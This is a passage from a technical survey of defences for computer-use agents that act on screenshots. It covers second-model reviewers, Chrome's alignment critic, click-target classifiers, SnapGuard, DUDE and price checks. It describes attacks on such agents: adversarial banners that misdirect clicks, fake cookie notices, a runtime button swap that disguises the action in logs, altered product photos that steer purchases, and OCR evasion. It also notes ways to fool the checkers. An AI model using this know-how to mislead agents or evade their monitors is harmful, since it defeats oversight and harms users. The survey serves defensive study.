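The researchers measured false alarms on 17 tasks that contained no attack. Eight used the Chrome browser and nine used other software, such as a spreadsheet or an image editor. UI-TARS had already completed all of them as an ordinary agent, so the sample leaves out tasks that were too hard for it.

The agent had up to five attempts at each task, and the counts in the table are cumulative, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. On the first attempt, the DOM check stopped none of the eight Chrome tasks and the combined check stopped two. By the fifth attempt, each had stopped three.

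In all but one of the false alarms, a checker took a genuine cookie notice for a fake. In the other, Haiku mistook a spreadsheet cell for a malicious overlay. According to Foerster and colleagues, GPT-5 was better than Haiku at telling genuine notices from fake ones, probably because the screenshot contains more information than the list of page elements.

False alarms fell from four to three when GPT-5 was added, probably because the plans and Haiku's answers varied between runs. A second checker with a veto can't cancel an alarm raised by the first, and a difference of one task is well within chance.

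The low number of stops outside the browser is also weak evidence that the checkers cause few false alarms there, because they were looking for fake advertising banners and a spreadsheet rarely contains anything like one. Instructions that covered more kinds of attack would probably produce more false alarms outside the browser, and Foerster and colleagues report this trade-off between coverage and usefulness as a general result. The combined check also more than tripled the agent's model fees for the 17 tasks.

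### A wrong click with a plausible explanation

The second attack changed the pixels of an advertising banner so that UI-TARS would misread the rest of the page. In the researchers' demonstration on the drugs.com task, the program requested the link to the "Natural Product Database", but UI-TARS returned the position of a link to a drug called Rhapsido. Its written explanation was that the site categorised this drug as a natural product.

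The banner contained what looked like random noise. Clicking it would have alerted the checkers, so the attack sent the click to a genuine link elsewhere on the page. The DOM was unaltered, and the answer from UI-TARS seemed to fit the request. GPT-5 accepted the click, although it had the instruction and a screenshot showing that the link had a different name. At the time, the researchers had set the combined check to favour security heavily, which caused many false alarms.

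The attack required full access to UI-TARS's internals, but it didn't have to fool GPT-5's own vision, because it reached GPT-5 through the first reader's written answer. Choosing a checker from another developer therefore gives less protection in a review than it might seem.

Foerster and colleagues illustrate the pixel attack with this one example and give no success rate. The example shows that the combined check can fail in this way, but not what share of pages the attack would work on. The researchers also prepared the attack for one particular screenshot, allowing for some small variations such as a changing clock.

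### What a blind re-reading might have changed

GPT-5 could instead have received only the screenshot and the question "Where is the link to the Natural Product Database?", without the click on Rhapsido or the reason for it. A program would then have checked whether the two models had chosen the same element. To pass this check, the altered banner itself would have had to lead GPT-5 to the same wrong link. An attack computed only for UI-TARS would probably have failed to do that, and the program would have stopped the click.

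This is a prediction, since the experiment included no blind re-reading. It also didn't test GPT-5 with the coordinates but without the explanation, so it's unclear how much the explanation mattered. Even without it, GPT-5 might have accepted the drug link, because people looking for natural products could plausibly click on such a link.

A blind re-reading would also cause false alarms. GPT-5 would have to locate the link accurately, and every error in locating it would block a legitimate click. To reduce this problem, the system could ask GPT-5 for the name of the correct link instead of its position, and a program could compare that name with the text at the proposed click. But the two models might still choose different links when a page has several reasonable routes to the same information.

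Fake cookie notices would defeat a blind re-reading more easily. If the program asks both models where the cookie notice is, and the only one on the screen is fake, both may correctly report its position. In a review, the second model can at least consider whether the notice is genuine. An agent could use both methods, getting the blind answer before asking for a review so that the first reader's explanation can't influence the blind answer.

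An attacker who expected a second model could try to design one banner that misleads both. Foerster and colleagues leave such attacks to future work but note that other researchers have already demonstrated techniques for building them.

### Supervisor: checking the action against the request

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a second-model check against pages that try to persuade an agent to do something unsafe. In one example, a pop-up on a job site asks for an ID number before the application can continue. The agent reads the request correctly but wrongly complies. Their defence, a module called Supervisor, sits between the agent's decision and the browser.

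Supervisor uses a language model for four judgements. At the start, the model works out which kinds of action the user's request requires and how sensitive the information entered may be. A request to read product reviews, for instance, allows browsing but not downloads. Before a click, the model infers what the button does from its code and the surrounding text, since an agent may record both a download and a change of page as "click". Before the agent types anything, the model classifies the text as ordinary, personal or highly sensitive. It also compares the page with facts the user supplied, such as an employer's email address. If an action fails any of these tests, Supervisor blocks it and records the reason.

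Supervisor makes all four judgements from the page text, the user's request and the planned action, without using a screenshot. It would probably allow the click on Rhapsido, because following a link is a permitted action that reveals no sensitive data and doesn't contradict anything the user said. It could catch the misread invoice if the user had written "pay the $48 hosting bill", but not if the user had only asked it to pay the bill.

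Wu and colleagues tested five open-source web agents, all using GPT-4o, on 500 tasks with purpose-built pages. Without Supervisor, the attacks succeeded in 67.5% of cases on average. Supervisor reduced that rate by an average of 78.1%, to about 15%. AGrail, an earlier tool that checks planned actions against a list of safety rules, reduced it by 63.9%. Wu and colleagues say AGrail did worse because it infers permissions only from the request and the planned action, and doesn't compare the page with known facts.

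The choice of model inside Supervisor made almost no difference. On a sample of 100 tasks, the attack success rate stayed between 16.6% and 18.2% with seven models, from the small open model Qwen3-8B to GPT-5. Wu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes mainly from the module's structure. Another possible explanation is that every attack in the test either contradicted a fact supplied by the user or went beyond the requested task, the two things Supervisor checks for. In the job-site example, the background notes given to the agent stated that the application required no sensitive information. A small model can spot such a direct contradiction, but few real users would think to include that note.

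An inspection of 50 attacks that got past Supervisor supports this reading. Supervisor missed some contradictions on pages with a lot of text. In other cases the request was too vague, such as "complete the form", and Supervisor let the agent enter private information irrelevant to the form's purpose. It also misclassified some borderline data, treating "my office address" as an ordinary phrase.

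Supervisor interfered less with normal work than AGrail did. On 500 harmless tasks, the average completion rate fell from 81.7% to 79.0% with Supervisor, compared with 72.4% with AGrail, and tasks took 7.7% longer with Supervisor. These figures aren't comparable with the false alarms in CaMeL-NOVA, because they measure the drop in completed tasks rather than the number of tasks that a check stopped, and because Supervisor wasn't told to be suspicious of cookie notices.

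Wu and colleagues did not test Supervisor against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could try to influence Supervisor's decisions through the page, because much of the text Supervisor bases them on comes from there.

### Chrome's alignment critic

Google went further in keeping the second model away from the page. Its Chrome browser has an agent that uses the Gemini model to operate websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a *User Alignment Critic*, a separate model built with Gemini. After the main model plans each action, the critic judges whether it serves the user's stated goal. If the critic vetoes the action, it returns feedback so the main model can plan again. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to the user.

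The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't reach it directly, as a fake notice could reach Haiku through the DOM. But the critic has no independent view of the screen. If the main model misreads an invoice and proposes to pay $480.00, the critic can't check that amount against the $48.00 on the page. It would have reason to reject the payment only if the user had mentioned an amount. Parker does not specify what the metadata includes, so it's unclear how much of the main model's explanation of an action reaches the critic. An explanation like the one about Rhapsido could influence the critic too if it got through.

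The critic is better suited to catching false readings that lead the agent somewhere unrelated to the task. A variant of it checks any new website before the agent visits it, including when a page tries to redirect the browser. That could stop a fake cookie notice from taking the agent to an attacker's site, even if no model recognised the notice as fake. Chrome's design also withholds embedded content from the main model if it comes from a site unrelated to the task, which would hide many advertisements. Parker notes that the first version was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

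Another Chrome model does examine page content. While the main model plans, this classifier checks every page for attempts to manipulate the agent, and it can prevent actions that result from them. It detects injections, as do the classifiers that Anthropic runs over screenshots, but it doesn't check whether the main model has read the page correctly.

Google announced the agent, called auto browse, for paying US subscribers on 28 January 2026, according to Mynavi News' *ChromeのGemini統合 大幅強化、サイドパネルと操作代行機能「auto browse」を導入* (2026). BGR's *5 Big Changes Coming To Google Chrome In 2026* links the launch to the defences Google had announced in December. In August 2026, the critic still analysed only the metadata of an action, according to Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026). That post also describes rules that let employers block transfers of confidential data, and browser-history entries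 that show employees which pages an agent visited in the background.

Neither Google post gives the share of attacks that the critic stops or the share of legitimate actions that it vetoes. Parker mentions that Google measures its defences with automated attacks, but publishes no results.

For payments, Chrome also relies on the user. According to the December description, the agent tries to pause before a purchase and either asks for permission or leaves the last step to the user. Berschadski says any high-stakes action requires explicit approval. A user who reads the payment page at that point can notice a wrong total that the critic cannot detect.

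## Small classifiers that inspect the click target

A checker can stop a dangerous click without interpreting the whole page. It can crop the small area under the pointer and test whether that area resembles a button the agent shouldn't press. A classifier, a model that only sorts its inputs into categories, can do this in about 14 milliseconds. *Visual Confused Deputy*, from March 2026, describes and tests such a guard. The guard is better at recognising dangerous-looking buttons than at detecting clicks on the wrong button.

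### The visual confused deputy

In computer security, a *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its authority because someone has misdirected it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988. For example, a backup service might have permission to write to any file. Someone without access to the payroll records could name one of them as the backup destination, and the service would overwrite it. The usual remedy is to tie a file's name to the permission to use it, so that nobody can name a file they aren't allowed to change.

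A screen agent acts with the user's authority and selects its targets by position. The paper defines a *visual confused deputy* event as a click that lands on a different element from the one the model intended, based on the screenshot it received. The model may have misread the screen, someone may have altered the screenshot, or the page may have changed before the click. The usual remedy for confused deputy problems is hard to apply here because a pair of coordinates doesn't name the element to be clicked.

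### Swapping two buttons

The paper's example is a dashboard for a company's security team. An agent that helps junior analysts is allowed to press "Acknowledge Alert" but not "Admin: Reset Credentials". An attacker has used a malicious tool to take over the agent's *runtime*, the application that captures the screen and performs the clicks. Before sending a screenshot to the model, the runtime swaps the images of the two buttons. The model sees "Acknowledge Alert" in the admin button's position and returns that position. The runtime then clicks there on the real screen, which presses the admin button.

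An attacker can do this without knowing anything about the model. The altered screenshot contains no noise or strange text, because both pictures come from the real interface.

The researchers demonstrated only part of the attack. They built the dashboard, swapped the pictures and sent a real click to the admin button's position, which opened the confirmation dialog for the reset. They didn't have a model choose where to click, though a model that reads labels accurately would very likely choose that position. To complete the reset, the attacker would probably have to alter the next screenshot too.

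An attacker who controls the runtime could also press the admin button without consulting the model. The swap mainly helps the attacker hide the attack, because the log then contains a command that really came from the model and a screenshot in which that command looks right. Only a separate record of the true screen would expose the difference. The paper adds that the wrong click would pass for an ordinary agent error, but that explanation becomes less plausible as agents misclick less often.

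### Matching a click to stored examples

The guard intercepts each click and receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the agent's written reasoning. It cuts out a 100-by-100-pixel square centred on the coordinates. A model with 120 million parameters converts the square into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that represents its content. Training gives similar items similar lists, so the lists for two red "Delete" buttons should be closer to each other than to the list for a grey "Cancel" button.

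A program measures the closeness of two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom removes the effect of their overall size. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

The guard compares the square with two stores of example pictures, one of restricted elements and one of permitted ones. For the dashboard and similar tests, the researchers generated these examples. The restricted buttons had red backgrounds or warning icons, with labels such as "Delete All", while the permitted ones were green or grey, with labels such as "Save". *Nearest-neighbour matching* finds the most similar example in each store and classifies the square to match the closer of the two. For example,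 if the similarity is 0.80 for the closest restricted example and 0.34 for the closest permitted one, the square counts as restricted by a margin of 0.46, which is the margin the paper reports for the admin button.

Averaging the similarity over each whole store worked worse than nearest-neighbour matching. A button may closely match one restricted example and still have a low average because it doesn't resemble the others. In a test with six safe actions, averaging let three through and nearest-neighbour matching four. When the number of text examples was doubled, averaging let only one through, because some of the new dangerous examples overlapped in meaning with harmless actions.

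A text channel applies the same method to the agent's reasoning. Its restricted store contains phrases such as "reset all user credentials and passwords", and its permitted store contains phrases such as "acknowledge a routine alert notification". The guard blocks the click if either channel finds a restricted match.

The guard looks for suspicious content in the two channels but never compares them. If the agent writes that it is acknowledging an alert and the square shows the admin button, the guard blocks the click because the button looks restricted, not because it doesn't match what the agent wrote. If an attacker swapped two grey buttons labelled "Approve" and "Reject", neither channel would contain anything clearly suspicious.

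### Which screenshot the guard sees

The guard must capture the display directly to stop the swapped-button attack, so that it checks the real admin button and blocks the click. If it crops the screenshot supplied by the compromised runtime instead, the crop will show "Acknowledge Alert" at the admin button's position, and the guard will allow the click.

The paper doesn't specify which of these the guard does. A separate capture would be the natural choice, because the paper places the guard outside the agent's process and treats the runtime as untrusted. But it also describes the guard as receiving the screenshot along with the click, and doesn't identify the program that took the screenshot. The test results imply that the guard received accurate screenshots. In two of the eight dashboard scenarios, the agent gave a harmless explanation while its click was aimed at the admin button, and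 the image channel recognised the button both times, which it couldn't have done from a swapped picture. These results don't show whether a deployed guard would also receive accurate screenshots.

A later paper by the same team, *Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), combines the guard with a proxy that sits between the agent and the models it consults. The proxy handles the screenshots that the agent sends, so a compromised runtime could give it a swapped screenshot. The system sends risky clicks to a larger model for another check, but that model would presumably receive the same screenshot.

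Protection against swapping therefore requires a screenshot taken by a program that the attacker doesn't control. A developer who has one could add a simpler check, which the paper doesn't test, by comparing the area around the click in that screenshot and the agent's. The two areas would differ if an attacker had swapped buttons with different labels, even if both buttons looked harmless. The comparison would need to allow for animations and blinking cursors.

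### Results on professional software

The largest test used 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark covering 26 professional applications. For each screenshot, the researchers simulated one correct click and three wrong ones, giving 1,040 cases.

They report the results mainly as *F1* scores. F1 combines *recall*, the share of wrong clicks that the guard blocks, with *precision*, the share of blocked clicks that really were wrong:

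F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. The image channel alone had a recall of 83.1% and a precision of about 96%, which gives an F1 of 0.889.

| Rule | Wrong clicks blocked | Correct clicks allowed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 83.1% | 88.8% | 0.889 |
| Image, with text as an extra veto | 87.4% | 88.8% | 0.915 |
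| Both channels must match | 69.9% | 71.5% | 0.779 |
| Block every click | 100% | 0% | 0.857 |

The last row is calculated from the share of test clicks that were wrong, which was three-quarters, and is not a result from the paper. It shows that even a useless guard could get a high F1 on this test. The score would be much lower for an agent that usually clicks correctly. If an agent made 10,000 clicks and 100 were wrong, a guard with the rates in the second row would stop about 87 of the wrong clicks and about 1,100 of the correct ones, or roughly 13 false alarms for every error caught.

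The text veto caught 34 more errors without adding any false alarms, even though the text channel wrongly flagged 24.2% of correct clicks. Blocking every click that either channel flagged would have added many false alarms, so the veto must have been more selective than that.

The "both must match" result is hard to interpret. False alarms should fall if the guard blocks a click only when both channels flag it, and the guard should catch more errors if it allows a click only when both channels pass it. Yet this version did worse than the image channel on both measures. The researchers must have changed something else, perhaps the stored examples, so the low score is weak evidence about the rule itself.

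The image channel also doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't determine which button is the right one. The paper's analysis refers to the wrong clicks as "random crops", which suggests that the channel mainly had to distinguish interface elements from arbitrary patches of screen. An attack that steers the click onto another genuine button, as Ran and Zhao's did, would probably be harder to detect. Accuracy was 98% for Photoshop but only 75%, no better than blocking every click, for PowerPoint, Blender and Premiere, whose toolbar icons are small and similar.

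### Buttons that look alike

Many buttons look the same whether they do something harmless or harmful. The researchers tested 20 such cases with grey buttons labelled "Send", "Confirm", "Open", "Submit" and "Run". In half, the accompanying explanation described a dangerous action, such as "Sending stolen API keys to external server", and in the other half a safe one, such as "Sending the weekly project status update". The text channel caught all ten dangerous clicks and allowed all ten safe ones, while the image channel caught none of the dangerous clicks.

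This perfect score depends on the agent openly stating a harmful purpose. An agent that has misread the screen describes its action as harmless. The text channel flagged neither of the two dashboard scenarios with a harmless explanation. Tests with real explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model since superseded, have a similar limit. The channel flagged all 50 cases in which the researchers had replaced the explanation with a dangerous one, and it allowed 46 of the 50 originals. However, the replacements simulated an agent under an attacker's control, not one that had misread a page.

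Another test used 13 scenarios based on OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. The guard blocked all seven harmful actions, but according to the researchers, only one was a real mismatch between the agent's intention and the button: the agent meant to press "Cancel" and was about to press "Install Now". The guard blocked the other six because the buttons looked dangerous, and the user had requested some of those actions. It also blocked two of the six safe actions, a legitimate email and a deletion that the user had asked for, because their buttons were identical to harmful ones in the small square that the guard inspects.

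### Examples from another setting and attacks on the classifier

The guard needs stored examples that resemble the situations in which it will be used. The researchers took 99 harmful and 100 harmless task instructions from OS-Harm and classified each by comparing it with all the others. The text channel missed four harmful instructions, including "remove the watermark", and flagged two harmless ones. But when the stored examples came from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use software tools, the guard blocked every harmless OS-Harm instruction. An organisation would therefore have to collect and maintain examples for its own software.

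The researchers didn't model an attacker who targets the classifier. Such an attacker might alter a button's appearance until its embedding moves closer to the permitted examples. The attacker could practise on a copy of Agentic Intelligence Lab's *elephant embeddings v1 multimodal small*, a public model derived from the guard's embedding model, whose licence permits free use. An attacker who controls the page might not need to calculate anything, because the image channel relies heavily on styling and a plain grey "Reset Credentials" button might be enough.

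An embedding model can also fail because of ordinary software faults. vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) describes one such failure in software that uses the same embedding model to route requests. The deployed version gave the wrong subject area the highest score on 9 of 11 test images, and it scored medical X-rays as closer to semiconductors than to medicine. The model was sound, but the software around it resized images differently from the reference version, skipped a step that rescales pixel values, and combined the model's internal results incorrectly. One passport picture's similarity to the right description was 0.72 in the reference version and 0.16 in the deployed one. vLLM didn't test the click guard, but the same faults could make a guard misclassify buttons without any error message. Running the reference and deployed versions on the same images and comparing their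 scores exposes these faults.

### DUDE: judging a click against the task

A large "Download" button may be the right target on one page and an advertisement on another, so a picture of the button alone isn't enough to judge the click. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator that also receives the user's task and the whole screenshot. Their system, DUDE, targets deceptive design, such as fake download buttons and pop-ups that imitate the next step of a booking. The evaluator is a vision-language model with 2 or 7 billion parameters, much larger than the click-target classifier. It labels each proposed click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Only clicks labelled legitimate go ahead, and after any other label the agent has to try something else.

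The training penalizes some mistakes more than others. A correct label receives a reward equal to the confidence, γ. A wrong label receives −α × ω × γ, where ω is the severity of the mistake and α adjusts the penalty for ambiguous clicks, such as those near the edge of an element. Rejecting a legitimate click has a severity of 1, and approving a deceptive one has a severity of 10. With a confidence of 0.8 and α set to 1, the rewards for these mistakes are −0.8 and −8. When the researchers removed the severity weights, the rate at which the evaluator approved deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

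In a second stage, another model turns the evaluator's past mistakes into guidance, which becomes part of the evaluator's prompt. One rule is to avoid large, colourful download buttons when the task requires a particular text link.

Zhang and colleagues tested DUDE on 200 tasks involving news, booking, shopping and software sites. On its own, an agent using UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the first reader in CaMeL-NOVA, was deceived in 23.5% of tasks and completed 43.5%. Adding an evaluator built on the same model reduced the deception rate to 1.5% and raised the completion rate to 58.0%. A smaller evaluator, built on Qwen3-VL-2B, eliminated deceptive clicks but lowered the completion rate to 35.5%, which suggests that it also rejected many legitimate clicks.

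The other two agents rarely fell for the deception even without DUDE, in 2% and 4% of tasks. They failed mostly because their clicks landed on nothing useful. DUDE also rejects those clicks, which explains most of its effect on one of these agents, GLM-4.6V-Flash, whose completion rate rose from 9.5% to 60.5%.

DUDE's evaluator reviews the agent's proposed click without having to find the right element itself, so DUDE doesn't compare two readings of the screen. The tests used static screenshots with realistic deceptive designs, not attacks prepared against the evaluator. The pairing of a UI-TARS agent with a UI-TARS evaluator could be especially vulnerable, because an image altered to mislead one might also mislead the other.

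### SnapGuard: looking for signs of an attack

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that examines only the screenshot, not the task or the proposed click. If the page looks malicious, the detector blocks the screenshot before the agent can act on it.

One part of SnapGuard measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image by calculating the change in brightness at each pixel and then the variance of those changes. The researchers expected malicious content to make this variance unusually low, and they set a threshold of 4,450 to keep false alarms from this measure to about 5%. Two harmless examples scored around 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672. A harmless page that is mostly blank would also score low and could cause a false alarm.

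The other part of SnapGuard runs OCR twice, once on the original screenshot and once on a copy with the near-white areas inverted, which can reveal pale text on a white background. SnapGuard merges the two results and searches them for suspicious phrases, such as requests for passwords or orders to ignore the user's task, but it doesn't compare them with each other. Doing so could have flagged any text that appeared only in the inverted copy, since a person would probably not see that text on the page.

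SnapGuard detected an average of 66% of attacks across eight types, with an average false alarm rate of 9%, on a set of 2,185 malicious and 948 harmless images. Its F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o with a detection prompt, and it took 1.81 seconds per image. The false alarm rate was 14% for full screenshots, the kind of image an agent normally sees.

SnapGuard's detection rate varied greatly by attack. It detected 70% of pop-ups and 53% of attacks from WebInject, which makes nearly invisible pixel changes to a page. But it flagged only 13% of a set of manipulated screenshots from VisualWebArena, about the same rate at which it flagged harmless screenshots.

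Du and colleagues also tested JailGuard, which does compare readings. It makes several slightly altered copies of an input, runs a model on each and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of attack. It detected only 8% of the attacks on average and had a false alarm rate of 28%. The detection rate was probably low because many of the attacks consist of instructions that a model can read correctly from every copy.

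## Checking against text recognition and page structure

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule instead of relying on a model's judgement. If a user sets a limit of $50, a program can block any purchase above that price. A price of $499 fails this check regardless of any other text on the page, whereas a plausible excuse may mislead a second model, as happened when GPT-5 approved the click on Rhapsido.

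But the rule is only as reliable as the number it receives. That number usually comes from an OCR program that reads the screenshot or from a lookup in the DOM. Many modern OCR programs are neural networks, so attackers can try to mislead them much as they mislead vision models. If the OCR program reads $499 as $49, the rule approves the purchase.

### A purchase check step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee machine for at most $50. The agent proposes a click at (450, 320) and says the machine there costs $45, but it costs $499. Before the click, a checking program finds the item at that point, extracts its price, converts it to dollars, and compares it with both the $50 limit and the agent's $45.

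To find the item, the program can query the browser for the element at the click coordinates, then move outward through the DOM to the block that describes the whole product. If a transparent overlay covers the product, the browser returns the overlay instead. A program with only the screenshot must guess which nearby price belongs to the item, and in a crowded grid it may pick a neighbouring item's price. If the click is on a final "Pay now" button, the total may be elsewhere on the page.

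Extracting the price is difficult because a listing may also contain an old price, a price per unit, a monthly instalment and a delivery charge. OCR output usually doesn't show that the old price is crossed out. Some shops print the cents as small raised digits without a decimal point, which can make a price look a hundred times higher.

*Web Price Extraction* (Kositsyna and Lloret-Gazo, 2026) describes a program that finds prices in a page's code using rules about format, meaning and frequency. At first, 77.2% of the prices it extracted were correct. This rose to 87.3% when the program could adjust the weight of each rule and an algorithm tuned its other settings, but about one extracted price in eight was still wrong. The program doesn't run a page's scripts, so it misses any price that loads after the initial code. A checker inside the agent's browser can read the finished page and would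 probably do better. Rules written for a single shop can be even more precise, but they break when the shop changes its layout.

To convert the price, a program must know both the currency and the number format. "1.299" means 1,299 in Germany and about 1.3 in the United States, and the dollar sign can stand for US, Canadian or Hong Kong dollars. A program that ignored the currency when checking against a $50 limit would approve an item costing £45, which is more than $50.

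Checking a price against a limit is simple arithmetic, but the rule may not match what the user meant. A $48 machine with a $9 delivery charge exceeds the limit if the user meant the total. Other requests contain no limit. To check "the cheapest", the program has to extract every price on the page, and "the best deal" can't be reduced to a price.

Comparing the price the program finds with the one the agent reported can catch a misreading even when the user set no limit. In the example, the program finds $499 where the agent reported $45. If the program finds no price, it should hold the purchase, because otherwise an attacker could pass the check by making the price unreadable.

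### PriceBlind: altered product photos

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested a check of this kind against an attack called PriceBlind. The attacker is a merchant who makes barely visible changes to a product photo so that an agent picks the product despite its price. The changes push the model towards clicking the item and make the model's internal representation of the photo more like its representations of cheap household goods. The price on the page stays correct and legible.

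The researchers built 200 shopping scenarios in the style of Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each contained a cheap item ($10 to $50) and an expensive one ($200 to $2,000). They attacked two agents, Mobile-Agent-v2 and AppAgent, built on older open models whose internals they could fully access. Mobile-Agent-v2 chose the expensive item in 82% of scenarios and AppAgent in 79%, compared with 4% for each without the attack. The attack succeeded less often against commercial models whose internals the attacker couldn't see. The attacker also knew where the product would appear on the page, which an ordinary merchant might not.

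Qian and Kang inspected the explanations that the agents wrote in successful attacks. In 45% of them, the agent acknowledged the price and made an excuse, such as "Although this item is $499, it looks like the basic option". In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it gave the item a neighbouring product's price. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choice, but they affect which check would catch it. Comparing the agent's price with the program's would catch a price taken from a neighbouring product. In the $499 example, both prices would match, so only the limit test would stop the purchase.

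The attack also succeeded more often when the user's request was harder to turn into a fixed rule. In a supplementary test, it succeeded in about 68% of cases when the user asked for an item "strictly under $50", 91% when the user wanted a "budget-friendly option", and 95% when the user asked for "the best deal".

### How well Verify-then-Act worked

The study's defence, *Verify-then-Act*, uses specialised modules that are not neural networks to confirm critical constraints, such as a price limit, before the agent may act. Qian and Kang also tested two ways of hardening the model, Robust-CLIP and AdPO. Robust-CLIP retrains the image encoder, which converts pictures into numbers, to resist altered images.

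| Defence on Mobile-Agent-v2 | Attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% |
| JPEG compression | 72% | 94% |
| Slight blur | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-CLIP | 58% | 93% |
| AdPO | 53% | 95% |
| Verify-then-Act | 12% | 88% |
| Verify-then-Act with Robust-CLIP | 9% | 87% |

Verify-then-Act reduced the attack's success far more than any change to the image or the model. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 8 percentage points. Qian and Kang don't report whether the additional failures were legitimate purchases that the check stopped or wrong purchases that it caused. Adding Robust-CLIP cut attack success by another 3 points, or about six of 200 scenarios.

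The paper only outlines the defence. It doesn't explain how the modules matched a price to an item, what they did when they found no price, or how long the check took. It describes the modules as non-neural, but the separate OCR it recommends for prices may itself be a neural network.

The remaining 12% is surprisingly high for a price check. Every expensive item cost at least $200 and every cheap one at most $50, so a program that extracted the right price and applied a $50 limit would have stopped every wrong purchase. The failures probably came from wrongly extracted prices, prices matched to the wrong item, or requests that gave no numerical limit.

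The researchers designed the altered photos to mislead the agent's model, not the price check, so an attacker who knew about the check might succeed more than 12% of the time. Qian and Kang themselves warn that attackers could respond by targeting the OCR engine.

An appendix reports preliminary results for agents that receive the DOM. PriceBlind succeeded in 52% of cases when the model had both the DOM and the screenshot, and in 13% when it had only the DOM. Altered pixels can't directly affect a model that never receives them, so the 13% may largely reflect ordinary mistakes. The 52% suggests that accurate price text helps less when the agent's model receives it as an extra input than when a separate program tests it. Han and colleagues' results with the accessibility tree suggest the same.

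A price limit would stop an attack like Han and colleagues' only if the attacker's item exceeded the limit. If a user asks for a lamp under $50 and an altered photo makes the agent choose the wrong $40 lamp, that lamp still passes the price check.

### Attacks on OCR

Attacks on OCR are older than screen agents. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song, 2018) showed that minor changes to images of printed text could make a neural OCR program replace chosen words with their opposites, while people still read the original words. Changes strong enough to work on physical objects were generally so large that Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, rejected the images as too noisy. This limit does little to protect a screen agent, because altered text in a screenshot doesn't have to be photographed.

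Rewriting text is much harder for an attacker who can see only the OCR program's output. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack by submitting slightly altered pages to DeepSeek-OCR, a recent model that converts whole pages to text. In pilot tests, some pages made the model repeat itself or stop early. None of the nine pages in the formal test of general disruption met the researchers' strict standard for success, and the researchers didn't get the model to output text of their choice. This is weak evidence of safety, because the pilot was small and the attacker had no access to the model's internals.

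Making text unreadable is easier. Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, designed pictures of text that people could read but OCR would struggle with, so that students couldn't easily feed assignments to a chatbot. They combined stripes, noise, uneven opacity and altered spacing. On nine university assignments, the character error rate rose from 2.3% to 100% for Tesseract and from 6.9% to 55.9% for EasyOCR, both open-source programs. It rose from 30.7% to 48.1% for GOT-OCR2, a newer neural model. These changes are plainly visible, and they would mostly trigger a price check rather than get past it, provided the check stops purchases whose prices it can't read.

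The error rates on unaltered text also matter, because Salaun and colleagues drew that text in a web browser at an ordinary size. If a program misreads 2.3% of characters and the errors are evenly spread, a six-character price such as "$48.00" will contain an error about 13% of the time. This estimate is rough, because OCR errors tend to cluster and error rates depend heavily on the material. On a set of school reading passages, GOT-OCR2 had an error rate of only 0.8%.

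A price limit also accepts many wrong values. A $499 item passes a $50 limit if an attacker makes the OCR program drop the last digit, giving $49, or add a decimal point, giving $4.99. Requiring the OCR price to match the agent's own figure makes the attack harder.

A merchant who controls only a product photo could print "$29" inside it, and a poorly designed OCR check might take that as the price. Comparing the OCR result with the price in the DOM would reveal the difference.

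Hardening the OCR program offers limited protection. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing defences often work for only one model, reduce accuracy on ordinary text, and remain vulnerable to attacks adapted to them. Replacing OCR with a general multimodal model doesn't remove the problem either. *ArmorOCR* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 383 images containing text that people can read easily but current models misplace, overlook or misread.

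### Checking for expected text instead of reading it

*vWitness* (Shuang, Zhao and Lie, 2023) addresses a similar problem, with a person rather than an AI agent at the screen. The system protects users whose computers contain malware. For example, malware could swap the "Yes" and "No" labels on a strike vote page so that a worker votes the opposite of what they intended.

vWitness runs in a protected layer beneath the operating system, where the malware can't reach it. It takes its own screenshots at random moments, about four times a second, and compares them with a specification from the website's server. The specification lists the expected text, pictures and input fields with their positions. If the screen and the user's inputs match the outgoing request, vWitness signs the request, and the server can reject any request without a valid signature.

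Shuang and colleagues considered using OCR to read what the user had typed, but rejected it as slow and vulnerable to altered images. In their design, an untrusted browser extension reports the typed text, such as "100", and a small neural network checks whether each character shown in the field matches the reported one. This gives an attacker fewer options than OCR would, because a false character has to pass as the specific character reported.

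Comparing individual pixels would be fully deterministic, but it would cause many false alarms because browsers, operating systems and graphics settings all affect how a computer draws a letter. The researchers therefore trained the network on characters in 231 fonts, drawn by three browser engines on two operating systems. In tests, vWitness accepted all 100 web forms drawn under different conditions. Its image checker alone flagged 39 of 40 manipulated Android screens, and its text checker caught the last one.

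The text checker was less reliable against characters altered to mislead it. It judged an average of 37% of them correctly, compared with 13% for an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits. Restricting the page to one font and requiring near-certainty raised the checker's average to 69%. Shuang and colleagues argue that an attack is less likely to succeed because the attacker usually has to alter several characters to change a text's meaning. However, altering one digit can be enough to change a price.

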